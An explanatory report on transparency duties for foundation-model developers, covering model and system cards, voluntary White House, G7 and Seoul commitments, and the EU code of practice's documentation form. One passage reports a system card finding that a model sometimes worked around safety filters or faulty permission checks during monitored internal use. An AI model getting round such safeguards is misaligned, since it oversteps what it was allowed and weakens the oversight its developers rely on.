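# Transparency obligations for foundation-model developers: model documentation and capability disclosure without mandated audits

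## What are foundation-model developers asked to disclose, and to whom?

Foundation models are general AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that other organisations build into their own products. Transparency obligations are the laws, codes and public commitments under which developers describe these models to outsiders. They call for model documentation, a written record of what a model is, how its developer made it, what it is for and how people may use it. Many also call for capability disclosure, a statement of what the model can and cannot do, with supporting test results. The developer writes both, and usually no outside auditor has to check them.

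### From developer to user

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that learns from broad data and that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it didn't convey that these models are unfinished and still need adapting to a particular job. EU lawmakers chose "general-purpose AI model". Their definition, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, covers models that can competently perform many distinct tasks and that others can integrate into their own systems. California's statute, available as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses "foundation model" and defines it by a broad training dataset, generality of output and adaptability to many tasks. Its reporting duties apply only to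 "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

A homework tutor on a pupil's tablet illustrates the chain from model developer to end user. A developer trains the underlying model. A software company pays for access to it, writes instructions that make it behave like a patient maths teacher, adds a login page and a filter for bad language, and sells the product to a school. The school sets it up for its classes, and the pupil, who is the end user, types in questions. In EU law, the developer is the "provider" of the model, the software company is a "downstream provider" because it integrates a model into an AI system, and the school is a "deployer" because it uses that system under its own authority. Outside EU law, people often call both the software company and the school downstream deployers.

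Bommasani and colleagues warned that a foundation model passes its defects on to every model adapted from it. If a foundation model tends to mark an unusual but correct proof as wrong, an AI tutor built on it may well do the same, and so may competing tutors that use the same model.

### What the developer knows and the deployer cannot see

The software company sees the model's answers but not the training data, the developer's test results or the failures the developer has already recorded. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, gives the company more to examine, but the parameters do not include a list of the texts used to train them.

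Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, illustrates the kind of information a developer holds about its models. When asked factual questions without reference material, the model declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. For a company selling a homework tutor, this means a pupil may now get a wrong answer where the older model would have declined to answer. The company could discover this itself only by running a large set of questions through both models. Rarer behaviour is even harder to find. When Anthropic monitored internal use, it found the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, so a small customer's trial would probably miss it.

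Anthropic disclosed much less about its training data. It described a "proprietary mix" of public web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and added a few sentences on filtering and its web crawler. A tutoring company could not tell from this whether the mix covers its country's curriculum.

The worry that outsiders learn of such things too late predates foundation models. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) observed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that systematic errors in commercial systems had come to light only after the systems were in use and the people they harmed had complained. One of those people was Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student, after commercial facial recognition software failed to detect her face. She and Timnit Gebru later tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender, and found near-perfect results for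 lighter-skinned men and error rates as high as 33% for darker-skinned women. An average accuracy figure alone would not have shown customers this difference.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Researchers first tried to close the gap with standard documents. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component, however simple, comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet is a set of questions for a dataset's creators about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suited to, how they distribute it and who maintains it. The questions are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the process because they wanted creators to reflect on their choices while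 they could still change them. They acknowledged that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, a limit that later documents share.

Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues presented their proposal for the model card, a companion document for trained models, at a conference in January 2019. Each card would be one or two pages long, with nine sections.

| Section of a model card | Contents |
|---|---|
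| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact address |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses outside the model's scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect performance |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds and the reasons for choosing them |
| Evaluation data | Datasets behind the test results, and why the developer chose them |
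| Training data | The same details where possible, otherwise a minimum |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Ethical issues the model raises |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and advice to users |

If a card's quantitative analyses had reported results for darker-skinned women separately, they would have exposed the face-recognition failure before anyone bought the software. Mitchell and colleagues intended the cards for a wide readership, from software developers designing a product to people seeking a remedy for harm. As a concession to business, they let developers withhold proprietary training techniques, and they acknowledge in the template that details of training data "may not be possible to provide in practice".

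According to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), each of the two papers has more than 2,000 citations, and Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models, has adopted model cards. However, *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reported incomplete documentation for over half of the entries there. Model cards also suit foundation models less well than the models Mitchell and colleagues used as examples, which detected smiles in photographs and toxic comments in text. A foundation model may end up in tutoring software, a law firm or a call centre, so it lacks the obvious use and the obvious set of people to test it on that a smile detector has.

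System cards arose from a different complaint, that documenting a model covers only one part of a product. Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare the model to an engine, which goes nowhere without wheels and steering. In February 2022, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues) proposed documenting a system's components, how they interact and how the system uses data. Meta, their employer, published a prototype system card for the software that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explained that the same image classifier can help remove harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another, so a card for the classifier alone would not cover either role properly. Meta wanted ordinary users to be able to understand its system cards.

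In March 2023, OpenAI used the name "system card" for a different kind of document. Its *GPT-4 System Card* mainly reports safety testing. More than 50 outside experts tested the model for problems ranging from invented facts to help with weapons. OpenAI compared an early version that had few safety measures with the version it released, and described the model's usage policies, access controls and monitoring. It called the card "not comprehensive". Frontier developers now usually use "system card" to mean a long document, published with a major release, that reports capability and safety tests and the safeguards added. Anthropic's September 2026 card is more than 200 pages long and covers subjects including cyberattack skills, signs of deception and performance on professional work. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house.

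Developers still have no common format for documentation, so a document's title is a poor guide to its contents. Sidhpurwala and colleagues found that Microsoft published "Transparency Notes" and Google favoured model cards for much the same purpose, while Meta wrote its 22 system cards for general readers.

### The public, the regulator and the deployer

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should begin a disclosure by considering what decision its reader has to make. Benchmark scores may help a customer choose between models, they write, but are unlikely to mean much to a policymaker. Both have a stake in the argument, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that drafts disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope advises it. But the rules now in force divide information among readers in a similar way.

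The public, including users, journalists and independent researchers, needs to know what a model is for, what serious risks the developer found and whom to contact. It cannot have everything, because developers guard their trade secrets and, as Meta acknowledged in 2022, too much detail could help an attacker reverse-engineer a system.

To judge whether a developer is obeying the law, a regulator may need material that would be unsafe or commercially damaging to publish. California's statute requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which may include unreleased models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

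Deployers, such as the software company behind the tutor, need to know which inputs the model accepts, where it fails, what its licence forbids and when it changes. They also have their own legal duties to meet. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) lists changes between versions among the things that hospitals, schools and public agencies currently cannot see.

The EU separates these readers most explicitly. Its *Model Documentation Form* marks each item for downstream providers, who should receive it without asking, or for the authorities, who must request it. The form has no column for the school. Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*, written for New Zealand businesses, expects organisations that use these models to gain a better view of their training data, capabilities and limits. How much the school learns depends on what the software company passes on or what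 the developer chooses to make public.

### Promise, code and statute

The legal pressure on developers to disclose varies considerably. At its weakest, companies only make promises, which they can abandon without breaking the law. Leading developers made such promises at a 2024 summit in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compared eight policy frameworks as they stood that year and classed most as voluntary. Nearly all emphasized documentation, but few specified what it should contain.

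The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers to document their models whether or not they sign the code, with an exception for some open-source releases. The code, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, offers a ready-made way to meet that duty, though Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* points out that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Developers that don't sign must comply in another way. Signatories need only consider whether to publish the information they document.

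California went further and required developers to publish their disclosures. The legislature concluded that voluntary reporting had not been consistent or sufficient across developers, and that the state needed reporting that was "mandatory, standardized, and objective". Developers must now publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, which can be a system card or model card if it contains the required information. The largest developers must also publish a frontier AI framework that sets out how they plan to assess and manage catastrophic risk. Violations carry civil penalties, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Even so, a California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than the one Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before.

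None of these arrangements by itself implies an audit. Signatories to the EU code's transparency chapter check the quality of their own documentation. In California, the largest developers must state how much third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer that used none could comply by saying so. In a third-party evaluation, an outside body tests the model, usually by invitation and on terms agreed with the developer, as the research group METR did for Mythos 5.1.

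A mandated audit is a legally required examination in which an independent party measures the developer against a stated standard and reports a finding. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require frontier developers to undergo one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent in the laws of California or New York.

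## What do the voluntary frameworks ask for, and have companies kept their promises?

In July 2023, seven US companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would publish reports on what their new models could and could not do. Similar commitments followed from the G7 group of rich democracies and a summit in Seoul. None of these commitments carries a penalty. They overlap a good deal, and a thorough system card would satisfy much of the public disclosure they call for.

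### The White House commitments

Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), contains eight commitments, of which the sixth concerns documentation. Companies agreed to publish a report with every significant new public release covered by the text. Each report should describe:

- the safety evaluations the company ran, including tests for dangerous capabilities where publishing them is responsible
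- limitations that affect what the model is suited to
- the model's effects on societal risks such as bias
- the results of adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

These reports are for the public, on the grounds that users should understand the systems they use. The commitment includes nothing specifically for a company that builds on the model, such as the maker of the homework tutor.

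The commitments also leave out many models. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, while the September version covers models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under either version, a developer could release a smaller, cheaper model, which a tutoring company might well prefer, without having to report on it.

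The commitments include no procedure for checking on the companies. On the day of the announcement, an Associated Press report published by PBS as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that some commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold companies to account.

Whether the promises still apply is debatable. Companies intended them to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, but as of 2025 nobody had revoked the commitments, according to Wang and colleagues. California's law now covers some of the same issues for the most powerful models, so a signatory could claim that its promise to report publicly has lapsed, and the commitments don't specify who would decide.

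### The Hiroshima code and the OECD questionnaire

CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* records that G7 leaders agreed on the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* in October 2023. The code has 11 actions, and the third closely follows the White House's reporting commitment. It adds human rights risks to what reports should cover and asks developers to keep reports, instructions for use and technical documentation up to date. Unlike the White House text, it also mentions deployers, and reports should be clear enough for them and users to interpret a model's output. The first action calls for "independent external testing measures" but leaves developers to choose the testers and the tests.

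Unlike the White House, the G7 arranged some follow-up. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a reporting framework at the G7's request. Companies fill in a seven-section questionnaire, one section of which covers transparency reporting. Some questions need only a yes or no, with an optional explanation. The OECD estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete and tells companies to leave out confidential information.

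The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires companies to report every year and attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Its staff check that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not verify the substance of the answers. The OECD may remove a company from its public list for failing to report on time, giving inaccurate information or acting out of line with its report. But nobody has the job of comparing reports with conduct, so the OECD depends on journalists, researchers or employees to expose the last two problems.

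The first reports came out in April 2025, from 19 organisations according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Fayston Preparatory School. The OECD later analysed 20 submissions and found, in *G7 AI transparency reporting*, that companies selling to consumers published model cards or system cards, while those selling to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Disclosure by contract may be enough for an existing customer, but a tutoring company still choosing between models would have no contract to read.

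Reports were also hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, blamed the wide variation partly on the unstructured form. Participants wanted clearer guidance but strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, which they said could penalise honesty. A company that admits a weakness could indeed rank below one that keeps quiet. But deployers need some way to compare suppliers, which 20 free-form accounts do not provide.

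In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a shorter version of its Hiroshima reporting framework, open to deployers as well as developers, and announced that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it. The OECD will use reports received by September 1, 2026 in its next analysis, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies went beyond reporting on individual models and promised to publish safety frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Under the commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework should set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how the company will stay below them, and commit the company not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot.

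Two further commitments deal with transparency. Companies must tell the public how they are carrying out their plans, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the public benefit justifies. They should share any withheld information with "trusted actors", including their home governments. They must also explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing the risks and in checking whether the company follows its own framework. A company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so, much as it can under California's law.

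Signatories also reaffirmed existing good practices, including public reporting of capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. The text adds no detail on what those reports should contain and nothing aimed at deployers.

The Paris deadline made it easy to check whether each company had kept its promise to publish a framework. By then the number of signatories had grown to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. METR (2025) examined nine new policies for the components it had found in earlier ones, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights (the trained parameters), deployment safeguards, and conditions for halting deployment. It also mentions similar documents from IBM and Samsung. This comparison shows what companies wrote down, but checking whether they follow it would require evidence from inside the companies.

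The commitments have no expiry date, but there has been little visible follow-up. The UK government last updated its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025, to add signatories. The Montreal institute observed that speakers in Paris talked more about AI's benefits than its risks, and questioned what would become of the Seoul goals.

### Guidance from NIST and the Partnership on AI

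Developers can also follow guidance without making a pledge to a government. The best-known example is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It advises organisations to document a system's intended purpose, the limits of its knowledge, and the tests and metrics they used, in enough detail for others to make decisions about the system. It does not call on them to publish any of this. A companion document applies the framework to generative AI.

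The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) is specifically for model developers, and its advice varies with how capable a model is and how openly the developer releases it. It recommends public reporting, external evaluation and documentation for downstream use. That documentation is closer to what a tutoring company building on a model needs than anything in the White House or Seoul texts. The Partnership does not check whether developers follow its advice.

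| Instrument | Public capability reporting | Limits and intended use | Information for deployers | Outside testing | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Report for each significant release in scope | Yes | Nothing specific | Independent experts help with red-teaming | None |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Report for each significant release | Yes, with instructions for use | Reports clear enough for deployers | Yes, on the developer's terms | Yearly OECD questionnaire, substance unchecked |
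| Seoul, 2024 | Yes, without detail | Yes, without detail | Nothing specific | External red-teaming; other outside evaluation "as appropriate" | One deadline, in February 2025 |
| NIST, 2023 | Documentation, but no duty to publish | Yes | Enough detail to support decisions | Independent assessors are one option | None |
| Partnership on AI, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Documentation for downstream use | Yes, depending on the model | None |

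### How companies scored on the White House commitments

The most detailed test of these promises covers the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. They searched the companies' own documents, used an AI search tool to find more, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

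The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed more than a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

Companies averaged 64% on public reporting, but did much better on some parts than others. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since capabilities help to sell a model. All except Apple listed inappropriate uses. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. OpenAI, which ranked first overall, missed the points for reporting limitations and appropriate uses. A tutoring company would need to know both before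 giving pupils a model. The point for limitations required a company to describe limits specific to its model, so a general warning that AI makes mistakes did not count.

Companies did worse where the promise involved outsiders. Eight of the 16 had published evidence of external red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered every risk area on the White House's list. Companies averaged 34% on the commitment to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and half scored zero. Secrecy is a weak excuse for this result, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) identifies a related obstacle, the weak legal and technical protection for researchers who evaluate models independently.

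Half the companies did not make audio or image models but still received full marks for the four indicators on labelling AI-generated audio and images, which raised each of their overall scores by 13 percentage points. The study is also inconsistent on the security of model weights. Palantir scores zero in the text and 100% in the table, so the average is either 17% or 23%. Either way, this was the weakest area.

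An earlier check relied on the companies' own accounts. Wang and colleagues recount that in 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less of information sharing and public reporting.

Companies' own accounts can overstate how well they have kept their promises. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. The researchers preferred Anthropic's approach, a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions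 it has taken. They did not treat the page as proof of compliance, but critics can use it to decide what to check.

### What public evidence leaves out

A score of zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not establish that the company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything about their models, and some companies had good reason to keep quiet about the other commitments. For example, describing defences against insider theft in detail could help a thief. Still, each indicator on weight security was publicly met by at least one company, so the other companies could probably have disclosed something without much danger.

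Promises to share information privately are the hardest to check. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because they had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The information shared under these public agreements was not itself made public. Sharing between companies is also hard to check. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among Frontier Model Forum members to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but finds the details of its implementation and use unclear.

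The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. Early signatories outscored later ones, 69% to 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the promises better. Testing this would require knowing what each company was doing before it signed. The researchers propose that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they have done about each part of it.

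### Early access for the US government

The newest voluntary arrangement in the United States moves information in a different direction. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for giving the government early access to powerful models. It works in three steps:

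1. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Using it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers can give the government access to a covered model, under confidentiality terms, for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

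*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) summarises the second step as access before release. In the order itself, the 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch.

The order provides for disclosure to the state, so officials receive the model itself and can run their own tests, which gives them far more than a system card would. Officials may share the results with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require a public report or any documentation for deployers. Some organisations outside government may gain early access, and the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible recipients of cybersecurity tools, including covered models. That access need not come with an account of where the model fails, and the tutoring company would get neither under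 the order.

The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August 2026 but did not publish it. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, would learn the details. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) adds that the framework would exclude open-weight models. In September, the campaign group Protect Democracy went to court to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

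Officially, a developer that stays out of the framework faces no consequence. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, disputes that it works this way in practice. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models it covers and who has access to the framework.

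Conner makes the case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks after the controls took effect, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested this. On July 8, the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but he argues that once the government had forced one developer's models off the market, its rivals could no longer treat a request as optional.

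The sequence of events supports the argument well, particularly OpenAI's own explanation for the limited launch, but the argument describes the framework less well. The government imposed the export controls under a separate power, and GPT-5.6 reached the public weeks before officials finished writing the framework. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The events show that the government can delay a release with or without the framework. Outsiders cannot read the finished rules, so they cannot tell whether those rules make such delays routine.

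## What must a developer document under the EU code of practice?

Unlike the White House and Seoul commitments, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is based on a statute, the AI Act. Article 53 requires developers to document their models, and two annexes list the minimum contents of that documentation. The code turns those lists into a form and adds deadlines.

### The law beneath the code

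The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four duties for providers of general-purpose models:

- (a) keep technical documentation up to date, including the training and testing process and the results of the model's evaluation, and hand it to the authorities on request
- (b) give downstream providers documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties
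- (c) adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- (d) publish a summary of the content used for training.

The authorities are the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models) and the member states' AI regulators. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the documentation for these authorities, and Annex XII lists the minimum for downstream providers.

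*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) deals with points (a) and (b). Its three measures cover preparing the documentation, providing it and controlling its quality.

Signing the code is one of several ways to show compliance. A developer that follows a European harmonised standard, a technical standard written to match the law, is legally presumed to comply with the obligations the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, a developer can rely on the code, which carries less legal weight. A developer that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are adequate.

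The Commission presents the code as an easier way to comply, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, but Article 53 still applies to them if they place models on the EU market.

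A company that doesn't sign the code is free of its procedures, such as the 14-day deadline for answering downstream providers, which isn't in Article 53. It is less clear how much freedom this gives in practice. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office now expects developers to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so it has seen the correspondence, but it also earns money from compliance work. If Mätzler is right, the code is becoming the standard even for companies that rejected it.

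### Preparing, providing and checking the record

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must have documented every item in the code's form by the time it places a model on the EU market, although it may use its own format. It must update the documentation when relevant facts change, including when it releases a new version of the same model, and keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. An investigator could then establish what a developer had recorded about a model when, for example, a school bought a product built on it, even if the developer had since revised the documentation.

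Under Measure 1.2, a developer that signs the code publishes contact details that the AI Office and downstream providers can use to request information. The AI Office sets a deadline in each request. Downstream providers receive the part of the documentation meant for them and can then request more if they need it to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to their product or to comply with the Act. The developer must answer them within a reasonable time and no later than 14 days, except in "exceptional circumstances", which the chapter does not define. It may also protect its trade secrets and intellectual property. Downstream providers can therefore ask for a broad range of information, but the developer makes the first judgement about whether they need it and whether it is secret.

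It is also slightly unclear whether developers must offer the downstream information or companies must request it. According to the form's introduction, developers should make it available proactively, while Measure 1.2 has them publish an address for requests. A small software company would be wise to write to that address.

Under Measure 1.3, the developer must check its documentation for quality and integrity, keep it as evidence of compliance and protect it from unintended changes. The chapter encourages signatories to follow established protocols and technical standards but names none, and it does not assign any outside party to check whether the contents are true.

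The chapter requires anyone who receives information from the form to follow the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act. They must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, and secure the files against intruders. A completed form will therefore stay out of public view unless the developer publishes it, and a software company may hold information about a model that it cannot freely share with a school using its product.

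### The form, column by column

The *Model Documentation Form* has 36 labelled items in eight groups. Crosses beside each item show which readers it is for (the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers). Some items have separate versions for different readers, and the table below counts each item once per reader.

| Group | Items | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
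|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Model properties | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Distribution and licences | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Use | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Training process | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Training, testing and validation data | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Computing used for training | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Energy consumption | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 33 | 33 | 20 |

Seventeen items are for all three readers. They include the model's name and release dates, its general architecture, the kinds of input and output it handles, its acceptable use policy and the broad sources of its training data. Three other items are only for downstream providers and cover the technical means of integrating the model and the hardware and software it needs. These providers receive nothing on how the developer trained the model or why it made its main design choices. They learn the types and sources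 of the data and how the developer cleaned it, but not its quantity, the subjects and languages it covers, or the steps taken against bias.

When the AI Office requests information, it must state the legal basis and purpose, and it can demand only what is strictly necessary for the task. National authorities must request information through the AI Office, typically when they are checking a high-risk system whose maker did not build the underlying model.

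The AI Office and the national authorities have equal totals, but the AI Office is entitled to finer detail. For an invented model with 73 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), three lines of the form might read as follows, with training data counted in tokens, or fragments of words.

| Line | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total model size | 7.3 × 10^10 parameters | 50 to 100 billion | 50 to 100 billion |
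| Number of data points (training) | 5.2 × 10^12 tokens | 5 × 10^12 tokens | No entry |
| Computation used for training | 2.3 × 10^24 operations | 10^24 operations | No entry |

The code lets developers give downstream providers a size range, which may be less than the Act requires. According to the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, the minimum information these providers must receive includes "the architecture and number of parameters", and a range of 50 to 100 billion is a loose reading of "number". However, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate, so a signatory that gives only the range faces fairly little legal risk. Few customers would choose differently if they knew the exact figure.

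Most of the written answers are short. The form recommends a length for 15 of them, from 20 words on the architecture to 400 on the training process. These lengths total about 3,000 words, of which a downstream provider would see roughly 1,100. Anthropic's public September 2026 system card is far longer.

### No line for test results

None of the 36 items requires benchmark scores, capability test results or a list of known failures. The closest are two items in the group on use, and a developer could complete both without naming a weakness. Under "intended uses", a developer may describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts, so a list such as translation, data analysis and customer support would be enough. The next item offers a similar choice between the types of system that can incorporate the model and the types that should not. One item in the data group covers measures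 for finding bias in the training data, but it does not cover bias that remains in the finished model, and downstream providers do not see this item.

The form's omission of evaluation results originates in the annexes, since neither Annex XII nor the section of Annex XI that applies to all models mentions them. Article 53 requires more. Point (a) includes "the results of its evaluation" in the technical documentation, and point (b) requires enough information for a good understanding of capabilities and limitations. A developer could therefore complete the whole form and still not meet the article's requirements.

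The stronger reading is that a developer must give the authorities its test results whether or not the form has a space for them. The article describes the annexes as minimums, and its mention of evaluation results would add nothing if a developer could comply with a list that omits them. A reasonable argument against this reading is that lawmakers wrote a separate section of Annex XI requiring evaluation results for the riskiest models, which suggests that they did not expect the same detail from other developers.

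Measure 1.2 of the code covers the information developers give downstream providers. A software company that wants to know how often a model marks a correct proof as wrong has to ask the developer, so it must first suspect the problem. The developer need not run a new test to answer, since the measure covers providing information and does not mention producing it. Two customers who ask different questions may learn different things about the same model, and the developer has no duty to publish its answers.

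### What the riskiest models add

Developers owe more for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that could arise from the most capable models. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. For these models, the second section of the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page adds three items:

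- a detailed description of how the developer evaluated the model, with the results, the criteria and metrics, and the method for identifying limitations
- where applicable, the measures for adversarial testing and for adapting the model, such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose)
- where applicable, the system architecture, showing how the software components fit together.

Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to document how they carry out that chapter. They also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before the model goes on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the report describes the model and how the developer assessed and reduced its systemic risks. Smaller companies may give less detail. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of these reports "as necessary".

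This does disclose capabilities, but mainly to the regulator. Annex XII has no second section, so a company building on one of the riskiest models is guaranteed only the same minimum information as a company building on a modest one. To learn more, the first company can read the published summary, if there is one, or use its right to ask for information.

### Open-source models

Article 53 exempts some free and open-source models from points (a) and (b), but never models with systemic risk. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer must also publish the parameters and information about the model's architecture and use. A model with downloadable weights can still fail to qualify, for example if its licence forbids modification.

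The exemption frees developers from the whole Transparency chapter. A software company that picks an exempt model can inspect and test it freely, but it has no right under Article 53 to be told how the developer cleaned the data, and it cannot hold the developer to the 14-day deadline. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

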